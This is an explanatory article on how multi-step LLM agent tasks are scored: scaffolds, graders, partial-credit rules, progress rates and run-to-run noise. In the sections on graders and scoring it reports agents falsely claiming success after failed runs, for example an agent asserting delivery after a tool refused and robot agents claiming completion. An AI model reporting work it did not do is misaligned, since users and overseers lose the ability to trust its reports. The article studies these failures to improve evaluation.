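# Measuring multi-step task completion in LLM agents: completed steps, hard test cases and run-to-run noise

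## Agents, test cases, steps and runs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text. An LLM agent combines such a model with a second program that lets it take an action, such as searching a database, running a command or sending an email, read the result, and act again. Companies give agents work with many parts, such as repairing software or changing an airline reservation, and want to know beforehand how much of it an agent will complete. To find out, developers and researchers score the agent on a collection of prepared tasks, called a test or benchmark.

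An agent may finish two parts of a four-part task on its first attempt, all four on the second and three on the third, even if nothing has changed between attempts. Anyone reporting a result has to decide what counts as a part, whether to give credit for unfinished work, and how many attempts are needed for a reliable score.

### The agent loop

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to find the cheapest direct flight from Boston to Denver on 14 May, hold a seat, pay with the card on file and email the confirmation.

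The work begins with a prompt, a text that contains the request, the airline's rules and a list of the available tools. The model generates a response to the prompt, which here includes a tool call giving the name of the flight-search tool, the two cities and the date in an agreed format. A model only produces text, so a separate program, the scaffold, carries out the search. The scaffold (some researchers call it a harness) supplies the model with prompts and tools and runs the loop. It picks out the tool call, runs the search and adds the result, three direct flights with the cheapest at $129, to the text so far. It then sends the lengthened text back to the model, which generates the next response.

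The second response contains a call to hold a seat on the $129 flight, and the result is a reservation number with the status "held". The third contains a payment call, which returns an error because the card has expired. The fourth has no tool call, only a message stating that the booking succeeded and that the confirmation will follow shortly. The scaffold stops because there is no tool call to carry out. It would also have stopped at a limit on time or on the number of rounds.

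All of this is one run, meaning one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the loop a compact notation. In round k the model receives a context Cₖ and generates a response Gₖ, and the environment returns a result Rₖ. A run of K rounds then leaves the record

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

where ⊕ joins one text to the end of another and C₁ is the opening prompt. This record is the trajectory; "transcript" and "trace" mean the same thing. In the flight run K is 4, and the last result is empty. The notation assumes a scaffold that only ever adds to the context. Many scaffolds shorten or summarise a context that has grown too long, and from then on the model works from less than the full trajectory.

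Models handle text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude users puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters, so a 700-character email is about 200 tokens. The rate varies by model. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models can need up to about 35% more tokens than their predecessors for the same text.

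A model generates its response one token at a time. At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. The temperature setting controls this draw. A low temperature concentrates it on the most likely tokens, a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. Runs of an agent can still differ at temperature 0, although in theory they should be identical if its tools always return the same results. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times at temperature 0 on the same 500 software repairs, and its success rate ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Anthropic likewise warns that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. Some current models also don't support setting the temperature to 0. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error for any temperature other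 than the default, and Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2 as well.

### The scaffold is part of what a test measures

An agent's score can depend heavily on its scaffold as well as its model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds, including on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs. Claude Opus 5 solved 57.1% of the tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and 30.2% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in PI. Claude was therefore 8 points ahead of GPT in OpenHands but 30 points behind in PI. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary by chance, but chance alone probably doesn't explain Claude's drop from 36 solved tasks to 19.

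In one pair of runs, the model Kimi K3 attempted the same image-editing task in two scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen, and in both it left the image editor waiting for input that never came. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so the command never returned, the model received nothing further, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. The openJiuwen scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported the timeout to the model, which then identified the missing "quit" instruction, checked the image and finished in 11 minutes. The success was partly luck, because the stalled command had already written its output. Still, the failure under PI is poor evidence that the model could not recover.

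So "agent" has to mean a model together with its scaffold. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for its collection of 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks.

### Test cases and graders

A test case is one task with a starting state and a way of grading the outcome. In the flight example, the starting state is a database of flights, customers and payment cards. The tester restores it before each run so that changes made in one run don't affect the next. The grader judges the run and can be a short program, another language model with a list of criteria, or a person.

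A grader can check the final state, which is the condition in which the run leaves the database, files or mailbox, or it can check the record of the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may end by saying that the flight has been booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

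Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built an influential test along these lines. Its airline half has 50 test cases and a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the grader makes two checks. The first, r_action, is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct result and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contained the facts that the customer needed. The score is the product

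r = r_action × r_output

so a zero on either check makes the whole run a zero. The agent may search and chat in any order it likes, as long as it changes the right entries and no others.

Yao and colleagues point out that with that freedom, an agent can still score 1 after breaking the airline's rules by changing a reservation without first asking the customer to confirm. *EnvOpt* (2026) gives a stronger example from two runs of a task about delivering audio clips. In both runs, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. The agent then reported the failure honestly in one run and falsely claimed delivery in the other. In both runs it later obtained permission and delivered the clips, and the grader gave both full marks because it looked only at the final state.

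Checking the record would catch this, but a strict check on the record can cause other errors. Anthropic advises developers not to require a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer didn't think of. Graders of the final state can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Britain's AI Security Institute now analyses trajectories alongside pass rates, partly because a bug in the test can make an agent look weaker than it is.

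### Scoring a run that stopped halfway

A step is a unit of progress that the task requires. The flight task has four steps: find the right flight, hold a seat, pay, and send the email. The point at which the grader tests for a step is a checkpoint. Other test designers would divide the task differently, which would change the score. Steps are different from actions. The run above took three actions (a search, a hold and a failed payment) and completed two steps. If the model had searched nine times before choosing a flight, it would have taken more actions but still completed two steps.

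Here is what several plausible scoring rules make of that same run.

| Scoring rule | Evidence used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the agent's closing message | Last response | Success |
| Look for the word "booked" in the messages | Record of the run | Success |
| Require a paid reservation and a sent email | Final state | Failure |
| Require all four steps | Four checkpoints | Failure |
| Give credit for each step | Four checkpoints | 2 of 4, or 50% |
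| Require at least half of the steps | Four checkpoints | Success |

The first two rules are plainly bad because agents often report success on runs that failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate robots, 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs ended with a claim of completion, as did 70.9% of Codex's. A fresh model that saw only the final camera images recognised most of these claims as false, so the evidence of failure was often already available. Li and colleagues read 45 failed runs of Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4, and 35 of them ended with a report claiming that every requirement had been verified. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". An agent's own report is useful for checking whether it reports honestly, but it doesn't show whether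 the work was done.

The other four rules give different results for a better reason, which is that they differ in how they credit unfinished work. If rᵢ is 1 for a completed step and 0 for a missed one, the flight run is (1, 1, 0, 0). Requiring every step means multiplying the four numbers, which gives 0. Giving credit for each step means taking their mean, 0.5. The last rule passes any run with a mean of at least 0.5, so this run just passes. The right score for the customer, who has no ticket, is 0. A developer who wants to improve the agent learns more from a score of 2 out of 4, because an agent that failed at the first search would also score 0 under the strict rule. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of success rates in general and proposes reporting a progress rate alongside them. In one of its household tasks, putting a clean egg in the microwave,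 opening the fridge is the first of four subgoals and raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25.

Partial credit is harder to grade, though. Finding a flight doesn't change the airline's database, so the grader can confirm that step only from the record. Holding a seat does change the database, but the hold may expire before the grader checks.

The choice of scoring rule matters more on some tests than on others. Krsteski and colleagues rescored stored runs under different rules. On HarveyAI-Lab, a test of legal work, 0.17% of runs passed every check, while the average run passed 29.27% of its checks. The test has about 60 checks per task, which helps explain the gap. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work and has about three checks per task, the figures were 15.1% and 34.0%. The agents' ranking hardly changed on either test, but the legal test had only five agents.

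### Ability, choice of cases and luck

Even with a sound grader and an agreed rule, a single score for a whole test depends on the choice of cases and on luck, as well as on the agent's ability. When Krsteski and colleagues took the best available result on every task, the average was 0.97 for tests of calling software functions and 0.57 for tests of office work, so a test designer can change a score substantially by choosing which cases to include. Luck matters because the same agent can take a different course each time it attempts the same case. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500-case test, and the gap between an agent's best and worst runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. If an agent scores 33% where its predecessor scored 31%, it may be better or just luckier. More runs would help to settle which, but they would not correct an unbalanced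 choice of cases.

The invented data below illustrate these effects. One agent attempts four test cases, A to D, three times each, and the table shows how many steps it completes.

| Test case | Steps required | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

Each column is one run of the test, with the same model, scaffold, settings and starting states as the other two, so any difference along a row is due to chance. The agent finishes A in all three runs, and B and C in two. It never gets halfway through D, which has more steps than the other three cases combined.

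## What counts as a completed step

Researchers use the word "step" for at least four different things, and the same run can score well on one and badly on another. An action is one thing the agent does to its environment, such as a tool call. A conversational turn is one exchange between the user and the agent, and it may contain many actions. A subgoal is a condition that has to hold in the environment, such as a seat being reserved. A checklist item is any statement that a grader can mark true or false, including statements about what the agent told the user.

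The flight run, which ended with a failed payment and a false report of success, gets a different score under each meaning.

| Meaning of "step" | What the grader counts in the flight run | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Action | 3 tool calls, of which the airline's system accepted 2 | 67% |
| Conversational turn | 1 request with 1 reply, which was false | 0% |
| Subgoal | 4 (flight, seat, payment, email), of which the agent reached 2 | 50% |
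| Checklist item | 8 (right cities, right date, direct flight, lowest fare, seat held, card charged, email sent, honest report), of which 5 are true | 62.5% |

The checklist score is the easiest to change by splitting or merging items. Four of its eight items describe the choice of flight, so the agent gets credit four times for one search. Merging those four into one item lowers the score to 2 out of 5, or 40%.

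Published tests don't all use the same terms. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) limits its web agents to 15 or 25 "steps", meaning actions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, also uses "step" for an action and calls a unit of progress a "subgoal". Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals each, while a run can take hundreds of actions.

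*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) scores runs by checklist items and compares them in pairs, one run with access to a skill (a written procedure the agent can consult) and one without. In two of the pairs, all four runs failed, but partial credit was 0.478 higher with the skill in one pair and 0.278 lower in the other.

### AgentBoard's progress rate

AgentBoard (Ma et al., 2024) was an early attempt to score partial progress in the same way across very different tasks. Its 1,013 test cases cover nine kinds of task, including household chores, text adventures, web shopping and spreadsheets.

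For many of these, a person divided the goal into a sequence of K subgoals, g₁ to g_K. In the egg task, the three that follow opening the fridge are taking the egg, cleaning it at the sink and putting it in the microwave. A matching function f(s, gₖ) is 1 if the state s shows that subgoal gₖ is complete, and 0 if not. In the household tasks the function looks for a pattern in the environment's text, such as "You pick up the pencil" followed by a number. The progress rate after t rounds is

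rₜ = the maximum, over all rounds i up to t, of [f(sᵢ, g₁) + … + f(sᵢ, g_K)] / K

so it is the highest match reached so far and can never fall. On the egg task it can reach 1 only if a match, once made, goes on counting, since the agent may have shut the fridge long before the egg is in the microwave.

For tasks with no list of subgoals, the function gives the share of the goal that the current state satisfies, such as the share of spreadsheet cells that match the correct sheet.

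To check the measure, four of the paper's authors rated 60 trajectories for each of eight kinds of task without seeing the automatic score. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate for every kind of task. Because the raters had helped define progress, this is better evidence that the automatic score matches their definition than that the definition is right.

The models are now very old, but the way in which progress and success came apart is still instructive.

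| Model | Progress rate | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 70.0% | 47.9% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 30.0% | 7.6% |
| CodeLlama-13b | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-7b | 24.6% | 3.9% |
| Llama2-13b | 18.9% | 2.1% |

Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b both failed almost everything, but their progress rates differ by nearly 6 points. The larger of the two CodeLlama models ranks below the smaller on success rate but above it on progress rate. It often left out the "finish" action on tasks that involved tools, which lowered its success rate but not its progress rate. Ma and colleagues count this in favour of the progress rate, because it depends less on such quirks. That seems fair if "finish" is only a formality of the test, but leaving it out is a real failure if the agent has to recognise when a job is done.

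Progress rate does not always separate models better than success rate, despite the paper's claim. On web shopping, GPT-4 and Llama2-13b had progress rates of 76.5% and 63.5%, a gap of 13 percentage points, but success rates of 39.0% and 10.8%, a gap of 28 points. An agent earns most of the credit on this task by finding a product that resembles the requested one, which even a weak agent can do.

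### Step accuracy and prefix correctness

A progress rate measures how far an agent got but gives little information about the quality of its individual moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways to judge a move, using a simple task. The model receives a list that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words. It then receives words one at a time and has to keep a running total of their numbers.

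Suppose the numbers for four words are 5, −3, 10 and 4, so the correct running totals are 5, 2, 12 and 16. A model answers 5, 3, 13 and 17. It made a mistake at the second word, then correctly added 10 and 4 to the wrong total. Step accuracy measures whether each update is right given the previous state, so three of the four updates count as correct. Prefix correctness measures whether every total so far is right, which is true here only after the first word. Sinha and colleagues average prefix correctness over many samples and call the result task accuracy.

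Step accuracy is the better guide to where the model went wrong. Anyone who needs the total should look at prefix correctness.

The labelling scheme of Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, falls between these two. They took 200 tasks from four existing tests, covering question answering, web research, function calling and customer service. Five models attempted each task, which gave 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 agent actions. An action here is any message from the agent, with or without a tool call, and people gave each one of three labels:

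- +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, which includes spotting an earlier error and correcting it
- 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, such as trying a valid web address that turns out to be down
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as inventing evidence, breaking a rule or repeating a failed action unchanged

The flight run would get +1 for the search, +1 for the hold, 0 for the payment (the agent could not have known that the card had expired) and −1 for the false report.

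Fan and colleagues also give −1 to every action that depends on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. In the running-total example, the second, third and fourth answers would all get −1; they would also count as wrong under prefix correctness. If the model then corrected the total, it could earn +1 again, but under prefix correctness every later answer would still count as wrong.

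Two people labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of actions. Both could see labels suggested by three language models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions, its labels matched the originals on 84.06% of actions. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the job easier, but the gap between the two figures could mean that they also influenced the labels somewhat.

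Failed runs still contained many correct actions. On the function-calling tasks, 64.3% of actions in failed runs were correct, compared with 91.8% in successful runs. On the web-research tasks, 27.1% were correct in failed runs and 80.9% in successful runs.

The share of correct actions is a poor score for an agent because it can reward giving up. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct actions. It tended to quit hard tasks early, so it had less time to make errors. An airline agent that found the right flight and then stopped would score 1 correct action out of 1, even with three of the four required steps undone. A completion percentage avoids this problem by dividing by the number of steps the task requires.

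### Prefix executability

Prefix correctness is hard to apply to a real agent because somebody has to decide whether each action was right. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether the environment would accept every action so far, which is a narrower judgement that a program can make. An action is executable if the tool exists, the inputs have the right form, any record or value the action refers to exists, the tool's preconditions hold and the environment accepts the change.

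The program replays a run from its starting state and stops at the first action that fails. The position of that action is the first-error depth, or FED. If all T actions are executable, FED is T + 1. Each run then gets the score

(FED − 1) / T

which is the share of its actions that came before the first failure. In the flight run the third of three actions failed, so the score is (3 − 1) / 3, or 67%. Rezaeian and colleagues also report the share of runs with no rejected action at all, and the share of the remaining runs that succeeded anyway.

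One study tested four agent designs with three models on 564 tasks, for 6,768 runs in all. One design wrote a plan and followed it without checking it first. In another, a model checked and revised the plan before the agent acted on it. With GPT-5.4 on 200 function-calling tasks, both designs succeeded 94% of the time, so they would get the same score if only final success counted. But 94% of runs were free of rejected actions when the plan was checked first, compared with only 47% when it wasn't.

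The split was even wider with the weaker Llama-4 Maverick. It succeeded on 148 of the 200 tasks when following unchecked plans, but had at least one action rejected in 138 of those runs.

Plan checking brought no clear gain on 164 airline and retail tasks. With GPT-5.4, an agent that made no separate plan had the highest share of clean runs, 95%. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made in advance becomes outdated when a customer keeps adding information, but they didn't test this explanation. They ran each combination of task, model and design only once.

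The larger limitation is that an action can run without error and still be wrong, so an agent that books the wrong flight scores 100% if none of its actions produces an error.

### Hard cases

The definitions differ most on runs that don't go smoothly. In an example from Rezaeian and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete a contact. The agent passes the contact's phone number to a tool that expects an internal identifier, then corrects its error. The table also applies Fan and colleagues' labels to the agent's three actions.

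| Action | Accepted? | All accepted so far? | Label |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Delete the contact, giving the phone number as identifier | No | No | −1 |
| Look up the identifier | Yes | No | +1 |
| Delete the contact, giving the identifier | Yes | No | +1 |

This run has an executability score of 0, labels of +1 on two of its three steps, and full marks on a check of the final state. The rejected call changed nothing, so the mistake did no harm, and most users would agree with the final-state check. But if the agent had mistakenly entered another contact's identifier, the tool would have accepted the call and deleted the wrong contact, and the executability score would have shown no error at that point.

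An agent may also complete a step and later undo it. Say the airline's agent finds a flight, holds a seat and then cancels the hold while trying to fix the payment. AgentBoard's rule keeps the highest value reached, so progress stays at 50%. Wang and colleagues also keep the credit, because they count a subgoal as complete if any one action completed it. Gan and colleagues recalculate progress after every action, so their figure would fall to 25%. The highest value measures how far the agent can get, but it doesn't reflect that the customer no longer has a seat.

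Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes kept acting after it had completed every subgoal, in some runs for more than 50 more actions. Under their rule, any damage from these extra actions would not lower the score.

Order matters for some steps and not for others. The agent has to find a flight before it can hold a seat on it, but it could look up the customer's email address at any time. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks in which each subgoal depends on earlier ones. *ToolSandbox* (2024) allows for both kinds of step by using a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows run from events that must come first to those that must follow, and never form a loop. In one of its tasks, the agent may look up a contact before or after another required event, but must send the message after both. The scoring program tries every way of matching events to points in the run that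 respects the arrows, and keeps the best match. The test also has "minefields", events that must never happen.

Valid routes that the test's author did not foresee are harder to deal with. AgentBoard mostly removed such routes by rewriting the goals. In one science task the agent could vaporise a liquid with a stove or a blast furnace, so the new goal required the stove. AgentBoard made such edits to under 5% of all test cases, but to 36 of the 90 science tasks. An agent could still take detours as long as it passed through the same subgoals.

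The flight task also has this weakness. If the airline's system allowed direct purchases, an agent could pay without holding a seat. The customer would have a ticket and a confirmation, but a literal grader would report 3 steps out of 4. It would be better to count the hold as complete once a paid reservation exists. Steps are safest when they describe conditions that every valid route must meet.

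An agent can also complete a step by accident. One of AgentBoard's puzzles has the goal "block A is on block B, and block B is on the table". When both blocks are on the table, half of the goal is met and the match is 0.5. If the puzzle starts that way, any first action earns the agent half marks. A tester can prevent this by counting only conditions that were false at the start. To rule out lucky guesses on questions about data, AgentBoard accepted a correct answer only if the agent had queried the database, and it used questions that the models could not answer from memory.

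### Checks by program and checks by a model

Grading programs are cheap and consistent, but they can mark successful runs as failures. Gan and colleagues had people review the GPT-5.5 runs that an automatic grader had marked as failures on a set of 165 web tasks. In each of four settings, the reviewers found that 9 to 14 of these runs had succeeded, and counting them raised the score by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Common causes were correct answers in an unexpected format and changes to the website that the final check missed.

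The errors also distorted a comparison between action limits. In one pair of settings, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions appeared to reduce successes from 49 to 43. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57, so grading errors caused nearly all of the apparent drop. However, the reviewers checked only failed runs, so they could not find runs that the grader had wrongly passed, and their corrections could only raise the scores.

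A language model judge can handle unexpected formats and routes, and it costs far less than a person. Wang and colleagues' annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task. Their best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read each run in a single request, including screenshots, and graded all 305 tasks for about $250. Its final verdicts matched the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

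The judge did much worse on two other questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the human labels, it scored 61.9 on whether a subgoal was feasible and 74.7 on whether an action made progress towards it. People scored 91.6 and 94.1. Feasibility matters because some tasks contain impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. A model judge of this kind is therefore more reliable for identifying completed subgoals than for labelling every action.

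*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of check on the same runs. Its 258 test cases require an agent to read information from images and act on it, choosing from 511 tools. A program compares the changes in the database with the expected ones and calculates a score of 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of actual changes that were expected and R is the share of expected changes that happened. Near matches earn partial credit. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the whole run and passes it only if it meets five criteria, including correct details and no unwanted side effects.

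About half of the runs that scored at least 0.8 with the program failed the judge's check (52% for GPT-5.4 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5). Most of these failed runs did the main job but got a detail wrong or changed something they shouldn't have. The two checks also ranked the agents differently, with GPT-5.4 ahead on the program's score (0.865 to 0.848) and Claude Opus 4.5 ahead on the judge's (48.8% to 41.5%).

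The judge was stricter than the human experts. It passed 34 of 100 runs, while a majority of the three experts passed 44, and its verdict matched the majority's on 86. Using Qwen 3.5-397B as the judge instead raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 48.8% to 58.5%, although the ranking of the agents stayed nearly the same. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same test.

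A judge can also give the same run different grades. Ma, Feng and colleagues had the judge grade a fixed set of trajectories three times. The standard deviation of the success rate, roughly its typical distance from the average, was 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi K2.6. When they ran both agents three times from the beginning, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points.

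Repeating only the judging moved the scores about as much as repeating everything. Kimi's scores even varied more when the same runs were regraded than across fresh runs, although fresh runs should vary more because both the agent's behaviour and the judge's can change. Three repeats are too few to read much into that, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about half to six times the one calculated from three values. But some of the apparent inconsistency in an agent may come from the judge, and a tester can find out how much by regrading saved trajectories, without new runs. A check based purely on fixed rules would give the same scores each time, but it would also repeat any mistake, such as rejecting a correct answer.

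## Completion percentages for a test case and for a whole test

After the grader marks each step, the marks are combined into a score, first for each test case and then for the whole test. There are four common scores, and the choice among them can change which of two runs looks better.

### Four scores

Suppose a test has N cases. Case i requires nᵢ steps, and the agent completes cᵢ of them in one run.

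- The completion percentage of a case is pᵢ = cᵢ / nᵢ.
- The case average is (p₁ + … + p_N) / N. Every case counts equally, and statisticians call this a macro average.
- The pooled step rate is (c₁ + … + c_N) / (n₁ + … + n_N). Every step counts equally, so long cases count for more. This is a micro average.
- The full success rate is the number of cases with cᵢ = nᵢ, divided by N.

Here are all four for the invented agent, whose cases A to D require 4, 5, 8 and 20 steps.

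| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | All runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Completion of A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Completion of B | 100% | 100% | 60% | 86.7% |
| Completion of C | 100% | 50% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Completion of D | 25% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Case average | 81.25% | 65% | 75% | 73.75% |
| Pooled step rate | 59.5% | 40.5% | 62.2% | 54.1% |
| Full success rate | 75% | 50% | 50% | 58.3% |

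Run 1 has the highest case average, and run 3 has the highest pooled step rate. In run 3, the agent completed two fewer steps of B and three more steps of D than in run 1. Missing the two steps of B lowers the case average by 10 points, because they are 40% of one of the four cases, while the three extra steps of D raise it by only 3.75. In the pooled step rate, each of the 37 steps counts for 2.7 points, so completing one more step overall raises the rate.

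However, splitting a case into more steps can change the pooled step rate even when the agent does the same work. If another designer split A's four steps into 20 smaller ones, the agent's pooled step rate in run 1 would rise from 59.5% to 71.7% (38 of 53 steps), while its case average would stay at 81.25%. Splitting steps can still change the percentage for a single case, as it did with the flight checklist, but it can't give that case more weight in the case average.

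Test designers mostly use the case average. *CirrusBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for technical support tickets from a cloud-computing company, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) uses it for airline, retail and phone-assistant tasks. Pooling makes more sense when the steps are naturally comparable units, such as customer records to update, and the goal is to measure the total amount of finished work.

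### Bonuses, partly finished steps and mandatory requirements

Real scoring rules are often more complicated than these four. One variation is to add a bonus for finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, do this for their 175 simulated office tasks. Each checkpoint carries points according to its importance, and the score for a task is

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

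where S_full is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues wanted to give credit for progress while keeping a strong incentive to finish.

If every step is worth one point, the invented agent scores 78.1%, 57.5% and 62.5% in its three runs, for a mean of 66.0%. An unfinished case always scores below 50%. On case D, each of the first 19 steps would add 2.5 percentage points to the case's score, and the twentieth would add 52.5.

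The drawback is that very different agents can get the same score. An agent that finishes 40% of its cases and makes no progress on the rest scores 40%, and so does one that gets 80% of the way through every case but finishes none. Readers who also know the success rate can work out the average share of points earned. The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, which ran on the now superseded Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%, so it must have earned an average of 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the points per task.

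Another variation gives credit for steps that are themselves only partly done. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, present MemoryArena, a test in which each case is a series of linked subtasks, such as planning a trip for one traveller and then fitting in the friends who join later. Their hard progress score is a case average in which each subtask is either right or wrong. For the soft progress score, each subtask j first gets a fraction

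qⱼ = constraints satisfied in subtask j / constraints in subtask j

and the score for the case is the mean of these fractions.

The flight task shows how the hard and soft scores differ. Suppose the agent picks a direct flight between the right cities on the right date, but not the cheapest one, and then holds the seat, pays and sends the email. The agent met three of the four constraints for finding the flight. If the other three steps have one constraint each, the hard score is 75% and the soft score is 93.75%, even though the customer paid too much for the ticket.

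On MemoryArena's group travel cases, all 13 agents had a success rate of zero, with hard progress scores between 0 and 6% and soft scores between 0 and 62%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest hard score (6%) and a soft score of 44%, while Gemini 3 Flash had the highest soft score (62%) and a hard score of 1%. Gemini apparently met more of the individual constraints but hardly ever produced a complete itinerary.

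Comparing success with progress also requires knowing how success is defined. If it means completing every step, the success rate can't exceed the case average. But in MemoryArena's web-search cases, success depends only on the answer to the last subtask, and one agent had a 28% success rate but a 9% progress score.

A stricter approach makes some requirements mandatory, so an agent that misses one loses the credit for everything else. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) applies this rule to 50 tasks in two simulated banks. In the 25 single-turn tasks, the agent receives one assignment and no further messages from the user. In the 25 multi-turn tasks, a simulated bank manager supplies information, approves requests and changes instructions during the task. Each of four models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 200 runs per model in each setting.

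The reward for a single-turn run is the weighted share of criteria it meets. For a multi-turn run, it is the mean of two shares, one for checks done by a program and one for criteria, most of which need a model's judgement. In both cases, failing a mandatory requirement sets the reward to zero, and a run counts as a full pass only if its reward is 1.

| Setting | Model | Mean reward | Full passes | Runs with partial reward |
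|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 19 of 200 |
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 28 of 200 |
| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 4 of 200 |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 11 of 200 |
| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 21 of 200 |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 36.5% | 31 of 200 |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 42.5% | 3 of 200 |
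| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 13 of 200 |

In the multi-turn setting, Gemini comes second on mean reward but ties for last on full passes because its 31 partly rewarded runs were near misses, which must have averaged about 0.94 to produce these totals. On a task that involved funding a seasonal loan, Gemini had a mean reward of 0.922 but no full passes in eight runs. Opus passed the same task four times but had a lower mean reward of 0.856.

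GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge for these scores. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same saved runs, it agreed with Sol on 96.4% of the multi-turn criteria, but Gemini overtook Opus in mean reward, 0.571 to 0.566, while Opus still had the most full passes. Opus doesn't seem to have favoured itself, as its grading raised Gemini's mean reward by 0.061 and its own by 0.028. Rupawalla found all the differences between models on the multi-turn tasks too small to show which is better.

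### The argument for partial credit

Supporters of partial credit argue that on a hard test, where most agents fail most cases, it can separate agents that a success rate cannot. They also argue that it helps developers find out where runs go wrong, and that it should estimate an agent's ability better than a single pass or fail because it uses the result of every step.

Partial credit produces different scores for agents that all fail, as the group travel results show. It can also separate agents that complete the same number of tasks. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, had 12 models add features to existing software while a simulated user added requirements and reported faults. Four models each completed 43 of the 61 tasks, but the average share of requirements they met ranged from 79.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.5% for DeepSeek V4.1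 Flash. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 44, but met only 82.2% of requirements on average.

Such gaps may not reflect ability. Runs 2 and 3 of the invented data both have a full success rate of 50%, but their case averages differ by 10 points through luck alone. Feng and colleagues ran each model once per task in each set-up, so luck may also explain some of the gap between their tied models.

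Partial credit can also make it harder to tell strong agents apart. Chong and colleagues found that average progress was high for all the stronger models they tested, so it did little to distinguish them. On their easier airline cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 95% and GPT-5 averaged 92% when the simulated user was an expert. The group travel scores have the opposite problem, because they bunch together at zero.

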